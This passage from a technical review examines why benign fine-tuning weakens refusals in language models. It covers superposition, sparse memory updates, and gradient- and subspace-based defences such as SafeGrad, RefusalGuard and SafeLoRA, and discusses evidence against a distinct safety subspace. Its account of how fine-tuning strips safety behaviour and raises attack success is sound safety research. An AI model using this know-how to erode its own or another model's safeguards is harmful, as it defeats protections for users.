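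Narrowness as an explanation doesn't fit all the results, however. If variety were all that mattered, the random subsets should have done well, but they didn't come first in any of the 16 comparisons. The low-similarity subsets might be even more varied, but we can't tell from the similarity scores alone. A cleaner experiment would compare equally varied subsets at different distances from the fine-tuning data, using models that start with the same refusal rate and repeating each run over several seeds.

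### The same questions with familiar answers

In the single-output case, the damage was overlap multiplied by the error on the new item, so even a perfect measure of overlap would capture only one of the two factors. A result from Fraser and colleagues bears on the error. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written or otherwise unfamiliar answers with the model's own, then fine-tuned it on those. The questions were exactly as similar to harmful requests as before, yet the model ended up much less harmful than one trained on the original answers. On Dolly, its refusals improved slightly after the first epoch, then fell a little below where they had started.

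Fine-tuning the model on its own answers still trains it to answer questions, so training it to answer seems to do little harm by itself. The model already produces these answers, or similar ones, so there is only a small error to correct. The original datasets contain wording and content that the model would not have produced, and the cosine between hidden states doesn't measure that mismatch.

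## Sparse features and sparse updates in transformers

French's remedy for overlap was to represent each item mainly with a few hidden units. Transformers have a kind of sparseness without any such rule, but in their features rather than their units. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in Spanish or asking for instructions. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and that any one token activates only a small share of the features. Sparse features may protect old learning less than French hoped, because their directions overlap.

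### More features than dimensions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Language models seem to represent far more features than that, which is possible if the directions are only nearly orthogonal. Researchers call this superposition. If feature $i$ has the direction $f_i$ (of length one) and the activation $a_i$, the hidden state is

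$$h = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

A later layer can read feature $i$ by taking the inner product of the hidden state with $f_i$:

$$f_i \cdot h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk from the other active features, each contributing in proportion to its inner product with $f_i$.

If two features have directions with an inner product of 0.1 and both have an activation of 1, each reads as 1.1. If only the second is active, the first reads as 0.1 although it is absent, and the model can learn to ignore a signal that weak. But if ten features like the second were active together, the absent feature would read as 1, as if it were present. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of inputs are both active on only one input in 10,000.

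In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent many features in few dimensions and showed that it packed more features into each dimension when the features were sparser. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) replicated this. Superposition, in which features share dimensions, began when each feature was active on fewer than about 60% of inputs, and even tighter packing began at about 25%. Sparseness allows more overlap in these networks because features that are rarely active together can share dimensions with little interference, whereas sparser patterns usually overlapped less in French's eight-unit network.

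Rarely meeting protects the reading of features, but it doesn't protect them during training, because a weight change outlasts the input that caused it. Suppose an output reads the hidden state through trainable weights, and training removes an error of 1 on an input that contains only the second feature. By the single-output formula from the first section, the output for the first feature moves by 0.1. If training does the same for ten features that are orthogonal to one another but each have an inner product of 0.1 with the first, the output for the first moves by 1, even if no two of the features are ever active together. (If the errors had random signs, the shifts would partly cancel and typically leave about 0.3.)

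### Can fine-tuning merge features?

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, built a theory of forgetting on superposition. Pretraining text is so varied that any particular group of features rarely fires together, and the model does best by keeping their directions nearly orthogonal. Narrow fine-tuning data activate the same few features in almost every example. If $N$ features are all active at strength 1, cross-talk adds a total squared error of

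$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( \sum_{j \neq n} f_n \cdot f_j \Big)^2$$

With inner products of 0.1, this is 0.02 for two features and 8.1 for ten.

Training can remove this error by making the directions orthogonal or by merging them into one. Merging barely hurts performance on the fine-tuning data, where the features always appear together, and it frees a direction, which reduces cross-talk with the other features. Chen and colleagues argue that training therefore favours merging when dimensions are scarce.

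The damage appears on other inputs. If the two features from the earlier example merge, the model rebuilds an input that contains only the first as half the first plus half the second. Each then reads as 0.55, whereas before the merger the first would have read as 1 and the second as 0.1.

This false signal passes through the later layers to the output, where each possible next token gets a score. Suppose the correct token $y$ leads a competitor $k$ by a margin $M$, and the cross-talk shifts the final hidden state by $\delta h$. The new margin is

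$$M_{\text{new}} = M - (W_k - W_y) \cdot \delta h$$

where $W_k$ and $W_y$ are the weights that produce the two tokens' scores. The model's answer changes if the shift uses up the margin.

Chen and colleagues did not apply the theory to refusals, but it might apply to them. Training on Alpaca makes the features that mark a request fire together with those that begin a helpful answer. If some of these features merged, a harmful request would partly activate the start of a helpful answer, and a model that had been only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply could then comply.

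Combinations of active features probably matter more in pretraining than Chen and colleagues assume. They treat these combinations as negligible because two given features coincide much more rarely than one occurs, but there are also far more possible pairs than single features. In their formula, inputs with two active features outweigh inputs with one once the average number of active features exceeds about two, and a token in a language model probably activates more than that. If so, the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning is less sharp, though it remains plausible that narrow data make particular features coincide much more often.

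Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B separately on each of 14 tasks: eight in language understanding, three in programming, and one each in mathematics, logic and following instructions. They then measured average accuracy on 44 benchmarks not used in training. Their ordinary fine-tuning already mixed in one general example for every task example. They compared it with AEGIS, which adds a penalty when fine-tuning changes the margins between tokens on the general examples.

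AEGIS gave a higher average accuracy in all 42 combinations of model and task, by 0.1 to 5.9 points and about two points on average. The largest difference was for Qwen after training on programming exercises, where AEGIS scored 66.7% and the other method scored 60.8%. The main results include no scores from before fine-tuning, so they show which method preserved more of the models' general abilities but not how much the models lost with either method.

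Chen and colleagues also counted how often fine-tuning let a wrong token overtake the correct one on the benchmarks. When Qwen was trained on school mathematics, they found 2.3 million new cases with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5 million with AEGIS. The exact numbers may not be reliable, because the reported totals don't follow from the numbers of new and reversed cases.

After Mistral was trained on a task whose only answers were "yes" and "no", it wrongly predicted one of these words instead of the end-of-text token in more than 10,000 new cases. After training on mathematics or programming, the wrong predictions were often digits.

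This is good evidence that narrow training can carry over into unrelated outputs. It is weaker evidence for merged features, because a general habit of answering "yes" or "no" could produce the same errors even if no features had merged. Chen and colleagues measured the outputs but did not compare the angles between features before and after fine-tuning. They also report only the average across 44 benchmarks and don't name a refusal test among them, so the results don't show what happened to refusals.

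The theory suggests that mixing in general data could fail to preserve refusals. If a feature is active on one token in a million, a dataset needs about three million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it even once. The answers in the general dataset for Mistral contained about 552,000 tokens. If the features that trigger refusals are rare in ordinary text, such a dataset may contain almost nothing that protects them.

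### Overlap, fading and sparsity

Two other studies from 2026 did track individual features, though neither used a language model. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguished three ways to lose a feature. Its direction can turn towards those of other features (overlap), it can become weaker (fading), or later layers can go on reading the old direction after the feature has moved (readout misalignment). Overlap and fading both reduce what they call the feature's allocated capacity:

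$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and the sum includes the feature itself. If two features of length one have an inner product of 0.1, each has a capacity of 0.99. If the inner product rises to 0.9, each capacity falls to 0.55. Later layers can't recover lost capacity, but if a feature has moved without losing capacity, retraining the layers that use it can restore performance.

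In the toy model, every feature has its own trainable direction. A feature absent from the new task therefore does not change, unless the optimizer uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Features change most when both tasks activate them but use them for conflicting purposes.

Masip and colleagues then trained such networks on five tasks in turn. The networks forgot most when every task activated all the features, even though each task depended only on its own features. They forgot much less when each task activated a separate set of features. This supports the idea that sparse activity protects old learning, but the protection was weaker in deeper networks, which forgot some of what they had learned even when the tasks shared no features. Transformers are deep, and their features share weights, so they are even further from the toy model's best case.

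Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five tasks, each with its own output layer. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart. They tracked the network's features with a crosscoder, a tool that finds a common set of features across saved copies of a network. Accuracy on old tasks fell, but the most important features did not overlap much more than before. To test whether the old output layers had become misaligned with the features, they rebuilt those layers to match the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped the others, so fading of the features was probably the main cause. Overlap was higher when the network had to tell all the classes apart. A language model is arguably closer to this second case, because it uses the same output weights for everything.

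These results contradict French less directly than they seem to. He treated overlap present before the new training as a cause of forgetting. Masip and colleagues measured whether overlap had increased afterwards, as one form the damage might take. In the vision transformer, the old features stayed active during the new tasks but contributed differently to them. Shared use of a feature could therefore have caused it to fade without turning it towards any other feature.

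Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, varied sparsity directly. They generated artificial data from known features and trained a network to compress those features into fewer dimensions. In two of the set-ups, it compressed 50 features into nine or five dimensions. Each task used its own features, and training on new tasks included some examples from old ones. They tracked each feature's strength (the length of its vector in the hidden layer) and its overlap with the other features, and counted a loss of strength as forgetting.

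Sparser features overlapped more, as in the toy experiments on superposition. Forgetting was worst for features that were both weak and heavily overlapped, while strong features largely kept their strength even when they shared directions with many others. Sparser features also tended to be stronger, so sparsity had opposing effects on forgetting, and the experiments don't establish that it reduced forgetting overall.

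These results are harder to interpret because the overlap measure depends on the lengths of the feature vectors as well as the angles between them. It adds up the squared projections of all the other features onto one feature's direction, so doubling the length of every vector would quadruple the measured overlap without changing any angle. Some of the extra overlap among sparser features could therefore reflect their greater strength. Wasilewski and colleagues also didn't link the loss of strength to wrong answers, which would be the equivalent of lost refusals.

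### Updating only a few memory slots

In French's network, sparse activity led to sparse weight changes because a nearly inactive unit's outgoing weights barely changed. In a transformer, though, one active feature usually involves many hidden units, so learning from it can change weights throughout a layer. Protecting old learning may therefore require directly limiting which weights change.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced one of its feedforward networks, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, with a memory layer. This is a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. Like Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, it reads only a tiny share of its locations at a time. The layer turns a token's hidden state into a query, finds the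 keys that match it best, and returns a weighted average of their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} s_i v_i$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of selected slots, $v_i$ is the value of slot $i$, and the weights $s_i$ are larger for closer matches and add up to 1. There are four such searches per token, each selecting 32 slots. The formula omits a further step that scales the result according to the input.

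Reading so few slots per token is not enough to prevent forgetting. A whole batch of training text can read thousands of slots, some of which help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots that are unusually specific to the batch:

1. Run the batch through the model and count how often it reads each slot.
2. Score each slot by its share of all the reads in the batch, multiplied by a factor that is large if the slot is rarely used elsewhere.
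3. Update the values of the highest-scoring slots, and freeze all the other values, all the keys and the rest of the model.

The score comes from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches (1,000, all ordinary web text), and $b(i)$ is the number of those that read the slot at least once. Suppose one slot accounts for 3% of a batch's reads but is read by 900 background batches, while another accounts for 1% and is read by nine. Their scores are about 0.003 and 0.046, so the second is much more likely to be updated.

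This method limits interference in a way that the formula from the first section makes precise. The layers before the memory are frozen, so an old input keeps reading the same slots with the same weights. If $T$ is the set of slots that may change, and we leave out the scaling step, one training step changes the memory's output for an old input by

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}} = -\eta\, e_{\text{new}} \sum_{i \in T} s_i^{\text{old}}\, s_i^{\text{new}}$$

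where $e_{\text{new}}$ is now the error signal that reaches the memory's output. The sum is the familiar inner product between old and new activity, restricted to the slots in $T$. If the old input reads none of those slots, its output doesn't change at all.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, one at a time. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one fact and updated 500 slots, or 0.05% of the memory. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, using F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. The initial scores were low, roughly 0.14 out of 1 for the models without a memory layer, so the absolute changes were fairly small.

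The methods also used different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues chose the one that worked best for each method. When they gave LoRA and full fine-tuning the simpler optimizer that the sparse method used, both forgot less but learned less. With that optimizer, the best LoRA run scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and its NaturalQuestions score still fell to 0.09. So the optimizer is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

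At least in the model with the memory layer, sparse activity helped limit forgetting only when training also avoided slots important for other inputs. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all of this model's weights, it forgot badly, even though it still read only a few slots per token. Updating every slot the model read for a batch caused more forgetting than updating only the highest-scoring ones, with about the same learning. Choosing slots by how often the model read them for the batch, without accounting for how often it read them on background text, also caused more forgetting.

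### Smaller gains in the follow-ups

Lin and colleagues used a model that had its memory layer from the start of pretraining. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) instead replaced three feedforward networks in a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with memory layers. They then trained these layers on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. They also tested another way to choose slots, which compares each slot's share of reads in the batch with its share in background text.

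Sparse updates again caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but neither selection rule was consistently better. TF-IDF preserved more when the model learned TriviaQA facts, while the new rule worked better on another set of questions. The model learned comparatively little with full fine-tuning in these runs, so the comparison does not show how much forgetting each method causes for the same amount of learning.

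The same four researchers ran a more careful test in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the model on 60,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They tested two versions, one that replaced three feedforward networks with memory layers, as before, and one that kept those networks and added memory beside them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

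| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, new selection rule | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| Replacement memory, new selection rule | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

With added memory and the new selection rule, the model forgot almost nothing, but it gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With Lin's TF-IDF rule, it barely learned the task, although its gain also rose to 2.5 points when it could adjust how much the added memory contributed. Replacing the original networks caused considerable damage and produced only a small gain.

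Sparse updates may have caused less forgetting than LoRA partly because the model learned less. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare the methods at the same medical score, and a LoRA run stopped after a gain of 2.5 points might also have caused less forgetting. They note that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the general training that prepared the memory layers.

The number of trainable weights does not explain the difference, since LoRA trained only about 9 million and the sparse run could change up to 44 million. Each sparse step changed at most about 1.4 million, but different batches selected different slots. LoRA's additions affect every input, while a changed memory slot affects only the inputs for which the model reads that slot.

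### What about refusals?

None of these studies tested whether sparse memory updates preserve refusals. The closest evidence concerns sparse activity in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) builds on earlier findings that safe behaviour depends on particular experts. It compared how the models routed harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. Even benign fine-tuning changed the routing and made the models noticeably more harmful, and larger changes in routing accompanied larger losses of safety.

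Sparse activity did not prevent fine-tuning from damaging refusals in these models, though it may have reduced the damage. Only a comparison with similar models without experts could show whether it did. The result is also weak evidence about Lin's method, which freezes everything before the memory layer, so the model would still read the same slots for a harmful request after fine-tuning.

Whether those slots kept their values would depend partly on the background text. When Lin and colleagues took their background counts from TriviaQA instead of web text, the model forgot significantly more, because the rule no longer identified the slots that other tasks needed. Ordinary web text probably contains few refusals of harmful requests, so slots that matter for refusing could look rare. The rule could then change them whenever the model also read them for a harmless question. Including harmful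 requests and refusals in the background text might prevent this.

The method may also work less well for benign fine-tuning than for isolated facts. Alpaca teaches a general way of answering, which could depend on many widely used slots, and the rule tends not to update those. The model might then keep its refusals mainly because it had learned little from Alpaca. A useful test would be to train a refusing model with a memory layer on Alpaca, using sparse updates, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and compare attack success rates once all three versions had learned the new data equally well.

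## Keeping updates away from safety directions

Sparse memory finetuning protects old learning by restricting which weights may change. Another approach lets any weight change but blocks updates in the directions that refusal depends on. This could work even if refusals and new skills use all the same weights, as long as they need different combinations of them.

### Removing a direction from an update

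Gradient projection starts with a set of perpendicular unit vectors, one for each direction to protect, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It subtracts from each weight change the part that lies along those directions:

$$\Delta\theta' = \Delta\theta - UU^{\top}\Delta\theta$$

In the worked example from the first section, the old item has the hidden pattern $(1, 0)$, the new item has $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the weights start at $(1, 0)$. Each training step on the new item moves the weights along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Protecting the direction $(1, 0)$ leaves only the $(0, 0.8)$ part of that movement. The first weight therefore stays at 1, and training moves the second to $-1.25$, where the new item's output is correct. The resulting weights, $(1, -1.25)$, fit both items, and ordinary training on the new item alone did not reach them.

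Projection slows learning, so each step now removes 6.4% of the remaining error instead of 10%. When two patterns of length one have a cosine of $c$, projection reduces the learning speed to $1 - c^2$ of the original, which is 64% for a cosine of 0.6 but only 2% for 0.99. If the patterns are identical, the network can't learn the new item at all. Projection therefore fails if useful learning needs the same directions as refusal, and researchers disagree about whether it does need them.

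The idea comes from continual learning, the study of training on one task after another. In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato published a method that stores some old examples and alters any update that would increase the loss on them. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the same year, uses a penalty instead of a ban. It estimates the Fisher information $F_i$ of each weight, which measures how strongly the model's outputs on the old task depend on that weight, and adds a term to the training loss:

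$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Important weights can still move, but the penalty makes moving them expensive.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead uses projection during safety training, to reduce the damage that learning to refuse does to other abilities. It estimates a small subspace from gradients on general tasks and removes the part of each safety update that lies in that subspace.

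### SafeGrad: removing gradient conflict

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, took the direction to protect from a gradient. At each training step, their method, SafeGrad, computes one gradient for the new data and another for a small set of harmful prompts that the model should refuse. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, the new data would undo some of the safety training, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

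$$g_{\text{new}}' = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Otherwise it leaves the new gradient unchanged. In both cases it then adds the safety gradient, so every step also trains the model on its old behaviour, a form of rehearsal.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed into the training data. After Gemma-3-4B was trained to classify film reviews without SafeGrad, 49% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, averaged over several proportions of harmful data. With SafeGrad, 4% were unsafe, and accuracy on the reviews was 93.7% instead of 94.3%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

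It isn't clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning left 54.1% of answers unsafe, and mixing 100 safety examples into the data reduced this to 32.7%. SafeGrad, using the same kind of refusal examples, reduced it to 11.7%. But SafeGrad used a whole batch of safety examples at every step, so the model was trained on refusals far more often. The figure fell to 4.4% when the safety gradient came from a different loss, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts have moved from those of the original model. The main experiments don't include that loss without the projection.

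SafeGrad's projection would probably do little during benign fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients when the new data were entirely harmless, compared with −0.16 when they were entirely harmful. On average, then, the harmless data produced no conflict for the projection to remove. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that benign data can weaken refusals even when there is little gradient conflict.

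The blind spot described in the first section may explain this, because well-learned refusals produce almost no gradient. With SafeGrad's second loss, the safety gradient is exactly zero at the first step, because the model is still identical to the original. The projection can act only after the model's responses to harmful prompts have begun to change. SafeGrad might still preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning, but mainly because it keeps training the model to refuse.

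### RefusalGuard: a penalty on hidden states

RefusalGuard doesn't wait for a conflict. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first extracted a few directions associated with refusal from the hidden states of the original model. They then froze the model and trained small modules that edit its hidden states at selected layers. The training loss includes a penalty on any part of an edit that lies in the refusal directions:

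$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|P_{\text{ref}}\,(\tilde h - h)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are a hidden state before and after the edit, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the refusal subspace. If the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, the penalty is $0.09\lambda$ for an edit of $(0.3, 0.4)$ and zero for an edit of $(0, 0.5)$, which has the same length.

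The main experiments used a few harmful examples, but Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca). The table gives the range of attack success rates across three sets of harmful prompts, along with accuracy on the new task.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
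|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because LoRA changes the weights, whereas RefusalGuard edits the hidden states of a frozen model. A separate experiment isolates it by varying the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. With no penalty, training raised the attack success rate from 7% to 41%, so editing hidden states does not by itself protect refusals. The rate after training was 12% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% with $\lambda = 0.5$. This steady decline is the best evidence in the study that the penalty works. The utility score also fell, from 78.1% with no penalty to 77.2% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 74.9% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

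It is less certain whether the penalty works by protecting refusal in particular. Before fine-tuning, the hidden states for harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.91 with their own projections onto the refusal subspace. The square of that cosine, 83%, is the share of the hidden state's squared length that lies in the subspace. The subspace seems to have had only four dimensions, out of the 4,096 in the model's hidden states. Directions that account for so much of the activity probably represent more than refusal, so keeping them fixed could preserve many other behaviours too. Asif and Amiri varied the strength of the penalty, but a comparison with four equally active directions unrelated to refusal would be more informative.

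The precise figures also need some caution. Asif and Amiri describe exact match as a stricter measure than accuracy, yet exact match came out higher on GSM8K (for LoRA, 83.5% exact match against 81.0% accuracy). A stricter version of the same test shouldn't produce a higher score.

### The guard model that lost every refusal

Companies sometimes place a guard model in front of a chat model to screen incoming requests. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA, then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the hidden states within a safety subspace. The table shows how often each model refused 20 harmful prompts.

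| Guard model | Before | After Alpaca | After Alpaca with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Granite Guardian's loss of 85 points is the largest effect of benign fine-tuning covered so far, and the penalty prevented most of it. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are especially fragile because they concentrate safety in a few directions. The ratio of movement within the safety subspace to total movement in the hidden states was 0.77 in Granite Guardian, but it was also high (0.65) in WildGuard, whose hidden states moved much less overall.

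After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian looked more like a broken model than one that had lost its refusals and kept its other abilities. None of its answers to the harmful requests matched the keywords for refusal or compliance, and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as incoherent. The distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after only about 190 training steps at a low learning rate. The penalty may therefore have prevented a general breakdown.

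The test used only 20 prompts, so each answer counts for five percentage points. Searching for refusal keywords is also a poor way to test models that normally return a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". By this measure, Llama Guard 3 hardly ever "refused" even before fine-tuning.

A larger test of WildGuard is more convincing. On roughly 390 prompts from four benchmarks, with another model as judge, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. With the penalty, it was 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. Since the penalty uses harmful prompts throughout training, some of this benefit could come from repeated exposure to those prompts.

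The safety subspace is also fairly broad. To build it, Hossain and colleagues recorded how each prompt's hidden state differed from the average for its own group (harmful or harmless). They added 32 copies of the difference between the two group averages, each multiplied by five, and took the 32 strongest directions in the combined data. The copies all point the same way, so they supply only one of those directions. The others mostly describe how prompts vary within each group, for instance by topic. The penalty gives more weight to directions in which the prompts produce more activity. Hossain and colleagues call these weights Fisher information, but unlike the Fisher information in elastic weight consolidation, they don't measure how sensitive the model's outputs are.

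WildGuard's refusals also fell in the 20-prompt test, although this subspace did not clearly collapse. The gap between its harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01, although the absolute distance shrank. Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had disrupted how the model used the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts to make a decision. If so, preserving a model's representation of harmfulness may not be enough to preserve its refusals.

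### Does a separate safety subspace exist?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined the assumption behind these defences. They searched five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights for a subspace that affects safety but not useful learning.

They built candidate subspaces from weight differences. For each model, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of the version its developer had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each weight matrix by how much of this change each direction accounted for. The top $k$ directions formed the candidate. They built other candidates from models they had fine-tuned themselves on safe answers only.

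If safety training changed the weights mainly in directions specific to safety, the top directions should affect harmful behaviour much more than useful skills. Ponkshe and colleagues checked whether any effect was specific to the top directions by comparing them with a random selection of directions from the same decomposition and with directions from a random matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay within the candidate subspace. The top directions contained about the same share of the update as random ones but had more effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the full change remained when the update kept half of the directions. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, and the harmfulness score is a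 judge's average rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics, top half | Mathematics, random half | Harmfulness, top half | Harmfulness, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |

The top half scored higher than the random half on both measures in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that these directions amplify both useful and harmful learning because they are simply the directions in which changing the weights has a large effect.

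The effects weren't always equal, though. In Llama 2 7B, choosing the top half instead of a random half preserved 31 points more of the rise in harmfulness but only 10 points more of the gain in mathematics. Two of the Qwen models showed a similar imbalance, while the largest Qwen showed the reverse. Rounding explains some of this, since one point of accuracy is a seventh of that model's gain. The figures are still consistent with some directions mattering more for safety than for mathematics, even if they matter for both.

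In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues removed the top directions from the updates of models fine-tuned on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples. As they removed more of these directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions gave no advantage. Projecting one layer at a time didn't help either, and the result was the same for a Llama model that had learned safety through direct preference optimization.

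### Comparing whole subspaces

The third experiment asked whether some other safety subspace might exist outside the top directions. It compared updates from mathematics, harmful fine-tuning and the original safety training. For each pair, Ponkshe and colleagues took enough directions to capture a chosen share of each update and calculated their mode subspace overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_V^{\top} Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

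The columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the subspaces' dimensions. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between each basis vector of one subspace and each basis vector of the other. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. Two walls that meet at a right angle share one direction out of two, so their overlap is 0.5.

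If harmful fine-tuning reverses safety training within a dedicated subspace, the harmful and safety updates should overlap more than any other pair, but they never did. The strongest overlap was usually between the harmful and mathematics updates, and all pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. This is evidence against a dedicated subspace, but the harmful and mathematics updates may have overlapped more because both came from short fine-tuning runs that started from the same model. The safety update came from the developer's alignment training, which was much longer and started from the base model.

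In their fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the hidden states that models produced for mathematics problems and for two sets of harmful prompts. The hidden states for the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems, so there was no sign of a region of activation space specific to harmful prompts.

The hidden states for two groups of prompts can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The first varies widely in both groups, while the second is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both groups span the same plane, so their overlap is 1, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly, and a model could use it to decide whether to refuse. High overlap therefore rules out separate subspaces for the two groups, but a direction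 within the shared subspace can still distinguish them.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in individual models and that changing activity along them can alter refusals. They reject the stronger claim that refusal has its own stable subspace, which survives further training and can change without affecting useful abilities.

### Which results conflict

Defences that use weight differences conflict most directly with Ponkshe's results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one such defence, SafeLoRA, which defines a safety subspace by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one. If a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto that subspace, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

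SafeLoRA therefore keeps the part of the update inside the safety subspace, whereas the method in the two-dimensional example removes it. Ponkshe's first experiment is a close test of this approach, and showed that the part inside the subspace carries harmful learning as readily as useful learning. SafeLoRA would also leave unchanged an update that exactly reversed the safety training, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite.

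SafeGrad is consistent with Ponkshe's experiments because it doesn't need a permanent safety subspace. It recalculates the safety gradient at every step and removes only one direction at a time. That direction might be unnecessary for the particular task even if it overlaps heavily with useful learning in general.

RefusalGuard and the guard-model penalty contrast harmful and harmless prompts to find directions in hidden states, then discourage movement along those directions during training. Ponkshe and colleagues instead took directions from weight differences and removed them after training. Training under a constraint can lead to a different solution to the task, as it did in the two-weight example, which reached $(1, -1.25)$. Removing the protected direction after ordinary training would have left that example at $(1, -0.8)$, where the old item is correct but the new item's output is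 −0.04 instead of −0.4. Some of the utility lost in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiment could also come from removing directions after training rather than constraining them during it.

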